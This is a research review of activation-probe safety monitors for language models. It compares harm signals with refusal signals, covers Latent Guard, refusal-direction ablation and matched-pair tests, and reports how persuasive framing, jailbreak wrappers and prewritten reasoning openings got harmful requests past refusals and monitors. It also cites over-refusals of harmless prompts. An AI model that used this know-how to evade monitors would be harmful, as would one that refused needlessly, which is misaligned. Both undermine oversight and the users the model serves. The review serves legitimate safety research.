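Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry partly different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so some of the benefit may just come from a stronger intervention.

This complicates the search for a signal that a model is doing a task, because the model does the task in both conditions and never describes it. Much of the difference between two sets of activations can therefore come from how the user set the task. A monitor trained on direct requests for phishing emails might miss a user who pastes in three such emails and leaves space for a fourth. Davidson and colleagues expect this dependence on how the task is set to make tasks harder to monitor in realistic prompts. They tested small models and point out that failing to find a common representation doesn't prove there isn't one.

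### Concepts that are present but unused

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could keep a concept in their activations separate from the text they were processing. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations at every token of an unrelated sentence.

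Under the same injection, the model received one of two prompts. The first asked what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and the second asked it to repeat the sentence. Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs. On the first prompt, another model judged which of ten words the answer was closest to, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On the second, only an exact copy counted. With a moderate injection about two-thirds of the way through the layers, Claude Opus 4.1 could name the injected word on the first prompt and copy the sentence on the second. Every Claude model in the comparison got both right well above chance. Lindsey treats the result only as proof that the ability exists, because small changes to the prompt can matter. For example, removing the words "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse.

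The injected pattern was the same in both runs, and the prompt determined whether it affected the answer. A monitor using a probe for "bread" at those tokens would presumably give a high score both times, although one of the two outputs had nothing to do with bread.

The experiment doesn't establish that models process information in a special way when they describe themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this argument about related studies, in which models explained their own activations better than other models could. It argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own representations and another model would first have to translate them.

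Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to comparing an instruction a model follows with words it merely reads. He asked Claude to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely its activations matched the pattern for that word. The match was stronger when he told Claude to think about aquariums than when he told it not to, even though both prompts contained the word. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

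The difference shrank or disappeared when the prompt only contained a remark, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". So the activations depended on what Claude was told to do with the word, not just on whether the surrounding phrase was positive or negative. But even when told not to think about the word, Claude often represented it more strongly than words that weren't in the prompt, so a threshold low enough to catch every instance of compliance would also flag some of these cases.

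This problem is harder when monitoring an AI agent. A web page may contain the command "forward this message to everyone", and the agent may summarise the page or obey it. Lindsey varied the wording of the prompt, but a direct test would keep the command fixed and compare runs where the model obeyed it with runs where it only read it.

### Whose words the model is processing

A model might also process its own words differently from text from other sources. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of chat models' next-token predictions on their own text and on text from elsewhere. Entropy is low when a model is confident, meaning it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. It was three to four times lower on the models' own replies. Some of that gap comes from the chat format, but with the format held constant, each of five large models still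 had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's replies to the same prompts. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

The activations also differed when Asvin G. and Lindsey gave a model conversations in the same format, once with its own replies and once with replies from a small Qwen model. The directions that tracked surprise and uncertainty in the two cases were nearly at right angles, so a probe trained on one case might work poorly on the other. This is a concern for monitors trained on recordings of other models, including Alfano and colleagues' cyber monitor, which was partly trained that way. Changing many of these directions also had little effect on the output, so a probe might be detecting a by-product of the computation.

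The same study shows a clearer split between doing and describing than the addition example does. A model becomes less confident when someone else has written the start of its reply and changed the topic, and it can also report this if asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey could reverse Llama-3.1-70B's report by replacing its stored activations for the user's request. They then split the effect of this change into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty had no effect on the report, and the remainder reproduced the whole reversal. The report therefore relied on a different mechanism from the one that tracks surprise and affects the model's confidence.

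None of this shows whether a model is doing something hazardous, because a lecture on phishing and a phishing email are both the model's own text. The study also didn't include agents, which constantly switch between writing their own text and reading files, search results or tool outputs.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. It uses the same representations whether the current speaker is the user or the model. A similar signal for intent might therefore show that the current speaker wants to deceive someone without showing whether that speaker is the model.

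### Reporting information and acting on it

Schneider and Anastasopoulos list 13 questions for future research, including the one about use and mention. As far as they know, many of the 13 are unexplored. They draw mainly on work from their own two labs and don't offer a full survey, but they do cite earlier work on a related question, whether what a model says about grammar matches the grammar it follows.

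*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) seems to be the closest work since then. They gave small models short texts in which an object has two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting. Each text ended by mentioning the object again. Other versions replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, reported speech or some other context. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at the final word recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painting's colour 94% of the time, where chance was 25%. The model therefore kept both colours available and had to select one when it answered.

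Another test compared reporting a colour with acting on it. The text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Steele and colleagues searched Qwen's activations for a small set of directions where copying in the values from another prompt would change the colour it reported. These directions changed the reported colour every time and never changed who received the object. A second set changed the recipient every time and the reported colour 32% of the time. In another model, Falcon3-3B, the separation was only partial, because changing the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

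This is the closest harmless parallel to the difference between quoting a procedure and carrying it out, because the model uses the same fact in two ways that depend on different directions. But a phishing email that the model reproduced in full would still be harmful, even if it were tagged as somebody else's words.

Steele and colleagues' results also show that two computations can differ without yielding a detector that works across contexts. Directions learned on one kind of context could control the others, changing Qwen's answer in 81–85% of cases, compared with 28–38% for random directions, so the models evidently shared some machinery across contexts. Yet simple probes trained to distinguish one kind of context from reality scored only about 0.60 on the others in two of the three models. A safety probe would likewise have to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Suppose that doing a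 task rather than describing it shifts a model's activations by (2, 0) for addition and by (0, 2) for translation. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates adding from explaining addition perfectly, but gives translating and explaining translation the same score.

A probe can also detect information that the model isn't using. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates how a model encodes text in its activations from how it then reads those activations out into a judgment. A probe replaces the second step with its own readout. Steele and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could decode the prompt's task throughout the text, but the representation that made the model perform the task was active only at certain tokens. At other tokens, a probe could correctly identify the task without showing that the model was performing it.

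## Does a probe read the harm in a request or the model's plan to refuse it?

When researchers study hazardous requests, the behaviour they most often record is refusal. A chat model with reasonable safety training refuses most requests that are plainly harmful, so a probe can score well on them either by recognising the harm or by detecting that the model is about to refuse. If the model is willing to write a phishing email, however, only a probe that recognises harm could still flag the request.

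In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported separate signals for harmfulness at the instruction-end position and for refusal at the reply-start position, a few tokens later. If that is right, a monitor that reads the earlier position could catch a harmful request even when the model is about to comply. Much of the evidence for two signals has held up, but the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built on it has done less well.

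In the studies below, researchers recorded whether the models refused each request, but they rarely checked whether the replies that weren't refusals contained anything a criminal could use.

### The refusal direction

A year earlier, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that largely controls whether the model refuses. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one average from the other:

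*r* = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

They did this at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens between the instruction and the reply, then kept the version of *r* that controlled refusal best. To erase it, they removed from every list of activations *x* the part that lies along *r*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. If *x* is (3, 1) and *r̂* is (1, 0), erasing the direction leaves (0, 1). With the direction erased, Llama 3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a US president's heroin addiction, which it normally refused to do. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

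The subtraction used to find *r* can't show whether *r* is a harm direction or a refusal direction. It compares harmful instructions with harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered most of the harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later reported distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds grouped separately from refusals made because the model lacks some ability. Steering with any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

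### Two positions, two signals

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked at the models' mistakes, meaning harmful requests they accepted and harmless requests they refused. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average each mistake was closer to. At the instruction-end position, accepted harmful requests were closer to the average for refused harmful ones, so harm determined the grouping. At the reply-start position, they were closer to the average for accepted harmless ones, so the grouping depended on whether the model would refuse.

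Subtracting the averages at the instruction-end position also gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.) Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the researchers needed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different words. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and required the answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

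This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that one represents a belief and the other a decision, because "No" is a refusal word, and a direction that only made such words more likely would also pass the test. When a commenter raised a related point on the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers replied that they detect refusal by matching phrases, and that their refusal direction may produce refusal words without a true decision to decline.

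Their monitor, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations *h* with the two class averages, *μ*₊ for harmful and *μ*₋ for harmless requests:

score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, *μ*₊) − cos(*h*, *μ*₋)]

Latent Guard reads the instruction-end position and flags any request with a score of zero or more. Each layer contributes the difference between two similarities, so a layer with similarities of 0.62 and 0.55 contributes 0.07. Zhao and colleagues report that, on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

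*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) also finds that models can represent harm without refusing. The study probed small models from four families, including versions from which hobbyists had removed the refusal direction. Probes detected harmful requests about equally well in the modified and original versions, with AUROC differing by no more than 0.003. Pooling activations over the request's tokens gave a harm direction 73° from the one found at the reply-start position, where unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. A probe therefore finds one of several usable directions, and calling it "the model's sense of harm" would overstate the finding.

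These probes may partly detect shallow features of the text. In the collections that Llorente-Saguer used, the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones usually didn't, so checking the punctuation would have separated them almost perfectly. He stripped the punctuation before training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* describes harm probes with an AUROC of about 0.9 on a model that had hardly begun training, and suggests that the probes were relying on a few telling words. In contrast, a harm probe in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) still separated the two classes on a version of XSTest where a classifier of surface features scored only 0.54. This agrees with Tsatsos's result on the original XSTest prompts.

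### Judgment, plan and noise

Mishra and colleagues put the dispute into a formula. For any monitor that reads a model's activations,

score = *a* × judgment + *b* × plan + noise

The judgment depends on the request's subject, the requested act and the context. The plan is the model's tendency to refuse. The numbers *a* and *b* are how much the judgment and the plan each contribute to the monitor's score. Mishra and colleagues call a monitor faithful if the judgment dominates its score, which is separate from how well the monitor detects harm.

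*a* and *b* can't be worked out from a probe's score, because the model judges harm and forms its plan from the same request. High accuracy doesn't help either, because models refuse the harmful requests in ordinary test sets and answer the rest. A probe that read only the judgment of harm and a probe that read only the plan to refuse would both be highly accurate.

We can avoid this problem by comparing two models, A and B, on only the requests that one refuses and the other answers. Suppose there are four such requests, and each model has its own monitor.

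| Request | Model A | Model B | Harm in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | answers | 0.9 |
| 2 | refuses | answers | 0.4 |
| 3 | answers | refuses | 0.7 |
| 4 | answers | refuses | 0.2 |

Say that both monitors measure only the harm in the request, so they give identical scores, those in the last column. Now compare each request that A refused with each request that A answered. The refused one scores higher in three of the four comparisons (0.9 beats 0.7 and 0.2, and 0.4 beats only 0.2), so the AUROC for A's refusals is 0.75. B answered everything that A refused, so the same comparisons count the other way and its AUROC is 0.25. The test statistic is

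disagreement statistic = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

which comes to 0. It would come to 0 for any four scores, as long as both monitors gave the same ones.

If each monitor measures its own model's plan, A's monitor scores requests 1 and 2 high, and B's monitor scores requests 3 and 4 high. Both AUROCs are 1, and so is the statistic. A shared judgment can't produce this result, because a single set of scores would have to rank requests 1 and 2 both above and below requests 3 and 4.

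In practice, even a good measure of a model's plan to refuse scores well below 1. Mishra and colleagues treated the probability that a reply starts with a word such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" as a nearly pure measure of this plan, and it scored 0.45. Their refusal labels were noisy because they counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A monitor that scores near 0.45 therefore captures about as much of the plan as one could expect.

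As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, a low value does not prove that a score is faithful, because any part of the plan that all models share would cancel out along with the judgment. The statistic will also count a judgment as a plan if model A refuses a borderline request because it judges the request more harmful than model B does.

### What the two positions contain

Mishra and colleagues studied 15 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. They tested 38 "readers", their term for ways of getting a score from a model. Each reader combines a method (such as Latent Guard's formula, a linear probe or a refusal direction), a training set and one of the two positions.

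For Latent Guard with its original recipe, the disagreement statistic on 1,048 prompts was 0.04 at the instruction-end position and 0.23 at the reply-start position. Both readings used the same formula and the same 200 training examples. Moving the reading by a few tokens, which contain nothing about the request, made the score depend on the individual model's decision.

A second check gave the same result. Among harmful prompts alone, a prompt the model refused scored higher at the instruction-end position than one it answered 71% of the time. That may not reflect a plan, because a TF-IDF classifier with no access to the model reached 62%. Whatever makes a request look harmful also makes models in general refuse it. So Mishra and colleagues compared refused and answered prompts only when the same share of other models had refused them. The figure then fell to 59% at the instruction-end position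 and stayed at 76% at the reply-start position.

Zhao and colleagues were therefore largely right about the two positions. The activations at the start of the reply show little of the plan to refuse in the early layers, and increasingly more from about 40–50% of the way through the network.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, offers a possible reason for the contrast. At a token close to the start of the reply, the activations of four models varied along only about 8 to 15 effective directions, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the request in the three models for which he reports both. Much of the request's detail may therefore be missing from the activations at the later token. He also found that refusal depended mostly on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 but on much broader moral content in Llama 3.1, so a plan to refuse is not just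 a copy of the harm judgment at a later token.

A replication by Mishra and colleagues on 18 models undermines one part of the original argument. Zhao and colleagues had found that models refused far less when the fixed tokens after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. In the replication, the replies without those tokens were mostly incoherent. Llama-3-8B seemed to accept 226 harmful requests, up from 39, but it actually complied with only 10% of them, down from 88%.

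### Catching harmful requests

On requests resembling the training examples, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and the TF-IDF classifier reached 0.96–0.98. Because scores this close to perfect can't rank the monitors, Mishra and colleagues assembled 2,248 prompts reworded to be misleading about whether they are harmful. The 1,712 harmful ones use slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks. Of the 536 harmless ones, 300 are wrapped in jailbreak-style text, and 236 are ordinary instructions with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal.

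The models' own refusals provide a benchmark for monitors, because they require no added monitor. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it flagged. A monitor that flags less than 32% of the harmful prompts at this threshold does worse than relying on the model's refusals.

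| What does the flagging | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own refusal | – | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard | activations, instruction end | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard | activations, reply start | 0.78 | 44% |
| linear probe | activations, instruction end | 0.81 | 32% |
| TF-IDF classifier | text | 0.75 | 24% |
| sentence-embedding classifier | text | 0.79 | 33% |
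| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.81 | 40% |

(These are medians over the 15 models. The linear probe and the first two text classifiers trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, and Latent Guard on its original 100 per class.)

At the instruction-end position, Latent Guard did worse than refusal in 13 models and better in none. Twenty times as much training data raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The linear probe did about as well as the classifier on sentence embeddings, so for the most part the activations of a large chat model gave it little information that a small text encoder couldn't provide. Its one clear advantage was on harmful requests framed with persuasive arguments, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher and the gap was reliably above zero in all 15 models.

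Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard at the instruction-end position in every model, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues had reported. The choice of threshold seems to explain part of the difference. When Mishra and colleagues used ordinary harmless prompts to set the threshold, a linear probe flagged 79% of the jailbroken harmful requests that the models had answered, but also 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, so it was reacting to odd phrasing as well as to harm. The 79% figure on its own looks like the robust harm signal of the earlier study.

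The figure of 44% at the reply-start position is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the extra detections can only come from harmful prompts that the researchers recorded as answered, and many of those were not properly answered. (The median gain over refusal within the same model was smaller, at 7 percentage points, because the gap between two medians needn't equal the median gap.) When Qwen3-8B was asked for statistics showing that blondes are dim-witted, it replied that there was no credible evidence for the claim. This counted as an answer because it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. Another language model judged 135 of these recorded answers from three of the models and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial, sanitised or refusals in other words.

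The reply-start reading flags some prompts that the model fully complies with. For example, it flagged a misspelled request for a fake news article about an imminent Tokyo earthquake, and Llama-3-8B wrote the article. The share of flagged prompts that got full compliance is unknown, because the judged sample came from answered prompts in general, not just the flagged ones.

Two further results suggest that the reading's advantage comes from the model's plan to refuse. Mishra and colleagues built directions purely to detect refusal, and these caught 40–45% of the harmful prompts, about the same as Latent Guard. Training a linear probe on more examples labelled for harm also made it worse at this position. With 100 examples per class, the probe beat the model's refusal by 8 points, but with 2,000 it fell 2.5 points short, because the training moved it away from the difference between refusing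 and answering. If the useful signal had been a judgment of harm, more labels should have helped.

The 38 readers divide in the same way. Readers with a disagreement statistic of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over refusal at the median, while those at 0.25 or more gained between 4 and 10. No reader fell in between. The readers share training data and methods, so they are far from 38 independent confirmations, but much of what the better ones detect is evidently information the model already has. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of monitors and attributes much of the overlap to explicit wording.

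The best detector in the study was Jev, a commercial model that reads a text, not activations, and answers yes-or-no questions about it with a probability. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate. Jev requires a separate call for every prompt, and its maker has not published its size or training data. Still, its result suggests that the text of these prompts contains much evidence that neither the probes nor the models' refusals used.

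### Two ways to misread "murder"

One harmless prompt caused a false alarm at each position, in different models. It asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged the prompt at the instruction-end position and not at the reply-start position. The false alarm came from the word "murder", even though the model had interpreted the request correctly. Gemma-3-12B refused the prompt, and its reply described the user's wish to murder the synonyms as concerning. For that model, Latent Guard flagged the prompt only at the reply-start position, where it reproduced the model's mistake.

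An operator could treat these two errors differently. Better training examples might eliminate false alarms triggered by a word. A false alarm that reflects an unnecessary refusal doesn't further inconvenience the user, who has already been refused, but it makes the monitor useless for finding where the model refuses too much.

Better examples do help with alarming words, and only here did a mostly faithful reading clearly beat the models' own refusals. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only the 236 harmless prompts with violent or criminal wording. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, at either position. A sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples gained only 3 points, as did Llama Guard 3. The shared training set included many harmless requests that sound alarming, but only the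 probes gained much from it, so the activations must have contained something useful that the embeddings lacked or made harder to extract.

But at that threshold, the linear probe at the instruction-end position flagged 59% of the harmless requests with jailbreak-style wrapping, compared with 4% for refusal. One prompt it now flagged asked about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, inside a fictitious system upgrade addressed to a "privileged AI". A company whose customers never write like that might accept these false alarms in exchange for fewer elsewhere, but for mixed traffic, the probe had only moved its false alarms from one group of users to another.

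### A willing model

A reading of the model's plan to refuse is available before the first word of the reply and takes almost no compute. In this study, it ranked requests better than the probability of an apologetic first word did. An operator could use it to send requests that would probably be refused to a more careful model, or to find requests that the model nearly refused.

A probe whose score depends partly on the model's plan to refuse can't serve as an independent check on the model. If a jailbreak or a clever argument makes the model less likely to refuse, it also lowers the probe's score, just when the operator needs a warning. This happens with persuasively framed harmful requests, of which the median model refused only about 5%. In each of three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely, between 366 and 568 of these 750 requests got an answer and also got past Llama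 Guard 3 and Latent Guard at both positions. In one case, a user who claimed to be interested in fraud prevention asked how fraudulent activities work, and Gemma-3-12B began to explain common techniques for fabricating invoices.

Whether that was a failure depends on what Gemma went on to write. A general account of invoice fraud would be discussion, and a template with instructions would be exercise. The label doesn't show which one Gemma wrote, because each reworded prompt kept the label of the original request. The outside model judged a sample of 45 answers to persuasively framed requests and found that only 4 gave harmful help. A monitor for hazardous output should arguably have let most of the other 41 through, but the study counts all 41 as missed harmful prompts. Li and colleagues argue that a monitor should predict the outcome that the decision will depend on. Here, that outcome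 would be the content of the reply.

A monitor might do better by reading both positions. A high harm score at the end of the instruction, with no sign of refusal at the start of the reply, would suggest that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. The monitor would still raise false alarms over words and odd phrasing, as the instruction-end reading does. It also wouldn't distinguish an explanation of phishing from a finished phishing email, because the model complies in both cases.

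Even a probe that reads the model's plan correctly predicts only how the reply starts. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a small coding model further trained on cyberattack data often began with a refusal and then produced the harmful content anyway. This happened in 9 of 10 cases where its initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6, and it remained common at higher probabilities.

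When a model reasons at length before answering, a probe reading taken before the reasoning may be out of date by the end. Reblitz-Richardson tested this kind of influence by writing the opening of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. An incriminating opening made the model refuse all 7 of the harmless requests he tried, and an excusing one made it comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests that it otherwise always refused. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the same prompt can lead to refusal or compliance depending on how the reasoning goes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal stays high throughout the reasoning and then drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. A monitor that took its reading just before the drop would wrongly predict a refusal.

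### How firm the result is

The weakest part of the October 2026 study is how it recorded refusals. Mishra and colleagues let each model write up to 256 tokens and searched the text for phrases from Latent Guard's list. OLMoE-1B-7B often began helpful answers with "As an AI", which the search counted as refusing. Qwen2.5-3B tended to refuse by changing the subject, and the search counted this as answering. The researchers excluded both models from the medians for the disagreement test. Better labels would probably identify more refusals of harmful requests, which would make the instruction-end monitors look worse by comparison and shrink the reply-start monitor's advantage.

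The matched comparison also uses few examples. In a typical model, about 24 flagged harmless prompts determine the threshold. Language models wrote and checked the alarming prompts, and about two of the ten pairs the researchers read were weak.

The probes were all fairly simple, and each used a single token position. Mishra and colleagues did not try probes that combine many tokens, or positions between the two they chose, so they would have missed a judgment of harm spread across the request. They ran two of the Qwen models with reasoning switched off and tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. A bigger model might represent intent in a way that a small text encoder can't match, and a commercial developer could train a probe on far more than 2,000 examples per class.

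Mishra and colleagues name several results that would count against their interpretation, all of which require someone to judge complete replies instead of searching them for phrases. One is an instruction-end monitor that beats the model's refusals when labels come from those judgments. Another is evidence that the model fully complied with most of the answered requests flagged at the reply-start position, since a plan to refuse could hardly explain those flags.

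## Do probes block legitimate work on dangerous subjects?

A content moderator may ask a model to sort scam messages by type, and a security analyst may ask it what a captured piece of malware does. Both are discussing a hazardous procedure in much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to carry it out. In the most direct test, simple probes trained on obvious examples either flagged most of the legitimate requests or missed a large share of the harmful ones. Almost all of the evidence concerns requests, not model outputs.

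### The matched-pair test

Schwarz began with an easy contrast between 100 blunt, harmful commands from AdvBench, such as one asking for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally, and 100 harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca, such as one asking for health tips. For each request, he listed the largest value that each activation at one layer reached anywhere in the request, and called this list *z*. The probe's weights are the average *z* of the harmful requests minus that of the harmless ones, the same kind of subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction.

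He used a second batch of the same size to choose the layer and to set the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests in that batch scored above it.

He then applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to 450 matched pairs. Language models drafted the pairs, and he reviewed and labelled every one. In each pair, one request asks for something that would help cause harm, and the other asks for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. The main test used 70 of these pairs, which he had first reviewed without knowing which request was meant to be harmful.

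| Model | AUROC, plain requests | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
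| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

On plain requests (more of AdvBench, with the harmless half of XSTest), the probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996–0.999). On the matched pairs, the AUROC fell to 0.701–0.860. Mishra and colleagues cite a lower range, 0.59–0.69, which does not match the main test. The probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones. Results were similar on the other three sets of pairs, where the probes caught 84–100% of harmful requests and flagged 47–100% of legitimate ones.

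These probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so an operator who had checked them only on that test would have expected almost no false alarms. But few of those prompts resemble professional work on a dangerous subject.

Besides the subject, length may help explain why the legitimate requests scored so high. The requests in the 70 pairs are 20 to 38 words long, whereas most XSTest prompts are short questions. Schwarz took the largest value of each activation across the request, and adding tokens can raise a maximum but not lower it. Length may therefore have shifted the scores of both requests in a pair, but it can't explain why the probes had trouble separating them, because the two requests are about equally long.

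A plan to refuse probably doesn't fully explain the false alarms either. Hobbyists had removed much of the tendency to refuse from the Llama model and the smaller Qwen, yet the probes on both still flagged legitimate requests at high rates.

### Right order, no threshold

The probes scored the harmful request above its legitimate partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, so they evidently picked up something about the requested act. A simple model shows why this wasn't enough. Suppose that a request's score is the sum of a part *T* that depends on the subject, a bonus *d* if the requested act is harmful, and some noise *e*:

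harmful request: *T* + *d* + *e*₁

legitimate partner: *T* + *e*₂

*T* cancels out within a pair but not between pairs. If *T* and *e* follow bell curves with spreads σ(*T*) and σ(*e*), then

share of pairs in the right order = Φ( *d* / √(2σ(*e*)²) )

AUROC = Φ( *d* / √(2σ(*e*)² + 2σ(*T*)²) )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For Llama, the two left-hand sides are 0.829 and 0.701. Solving for the spreads, about 70% of the variation among requests of the same class would come from the subject. For Qwen 2.5 32B, it would be a little under half.

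The model also predicts each probe's balanced error at the best possible threshold. Balanced error is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of legitimate ones flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The model predicts about 35% for Llama and 22% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Schwarz chose a new threshold using four-fifths of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and got 33% and 23%. The other three probes fell between those figures. So the original threshold was badly placed, but moving it would still leave many errors.

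Schwarz calls this pattern the Entanglement Wall and set conditions for it in advance. A probe must rank plain requests very well, lose more than 0.10 AUROC on matched pairs, order pairs better than chance, and still have a balanced error above 20% with a new threshold. It must also fail clearly at its original threshold. Each condition must hold with 95% confidence. The Llama probe and both Mistral probes met all of them. The two Qwen probes gave mixed evidence, mainly because 70 pairs were too few to rule out a balanced error below 20%.

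### Probes that block less

The name "wall" overstates the results, because other probes made different mistakes. Schwarz trained three more kinds of classifier on the same activations and the same 200 requests: logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation, and two that can fit curved boundaries. They flagged between 0% and 21% of the legitimate requests in the 70 pairs, but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. The same classifiers at the same thresholds had caught 92–97% of plainly harmful requests, so an operator relying on that figure would have badly underestimated how much the monitor missed.

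The best of these results came from logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B, which caught 47 of the 70 harmful requests and flagged 5 of the legitimate ones. That might be good enough for a first filter that passes suspicious requests to a slower check. With a new threshold chosen on matched pairs, logistic regression had a balanced error of about 16% on three of the five models.

Two further methods did better by discounting directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Suppose *z* has only two numbers. The first depends mostly on the subject and has a variance of 100, and the second depends on the requested act and has a variance of 1. If the harmful and harmless averages differ by (4, 2), a plain difference of averages uses (4, 2) as its weights, and the subject dominates the score. Dividing each difference by the variance gives weights of (0.04, 2), so the act dominates instead.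 (The real methods also allow for activations that vary together.)

Schwarz fitted these methods on about 3,000 hand-checked requests in 43 categories. On three models, they caught 87–97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13–26% of the legitimate ones. The most selective combination caught 66 of the 70 harmful requests and flagged 9 of the 70 legitimate ones. On the other sets of pairs, the methods flagged fewer legitimate requests (5–14%) but also caught fewer harmful ones (56–91%).

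This is a large improvement over flagging nearly everyone, though the figures may be too optimistic, since he picked the two methods after seeing that they ranked the pairs well. He also changed several things at once, including the training data, the prompt format and the way of combining tokens, so it's unclear which change helped. False alarms were still far more common than the calibration data suggested. The probes flagged only 1 of the 479 harmless requests used to set their thresholds, but at the same thresholds they flagged at least one in 20 requests for legitimate work on dangerous subjects, and at least one in eight in the main test.

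### Would training on matched pairs solve it?

One remedy is to train the probe on the distinction it has to make. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Classifiers trained on those pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of requests. A natural interpretation is that the activations already contained the distinction and the original probes were trained on the wrong examples.

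But the text alone contained most of this information too. Given the same labels, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 on the 70 pairs, and one that counted short sequences of letters reached 0.954. Adding predictions from activations to those of a text-only classifier did not improve the ranking for any of the three models tested. The activation classifiers did have lower balanced error rates than word counts (4–11% against 12%), which is weak evidence that the activations added information beyond the text.

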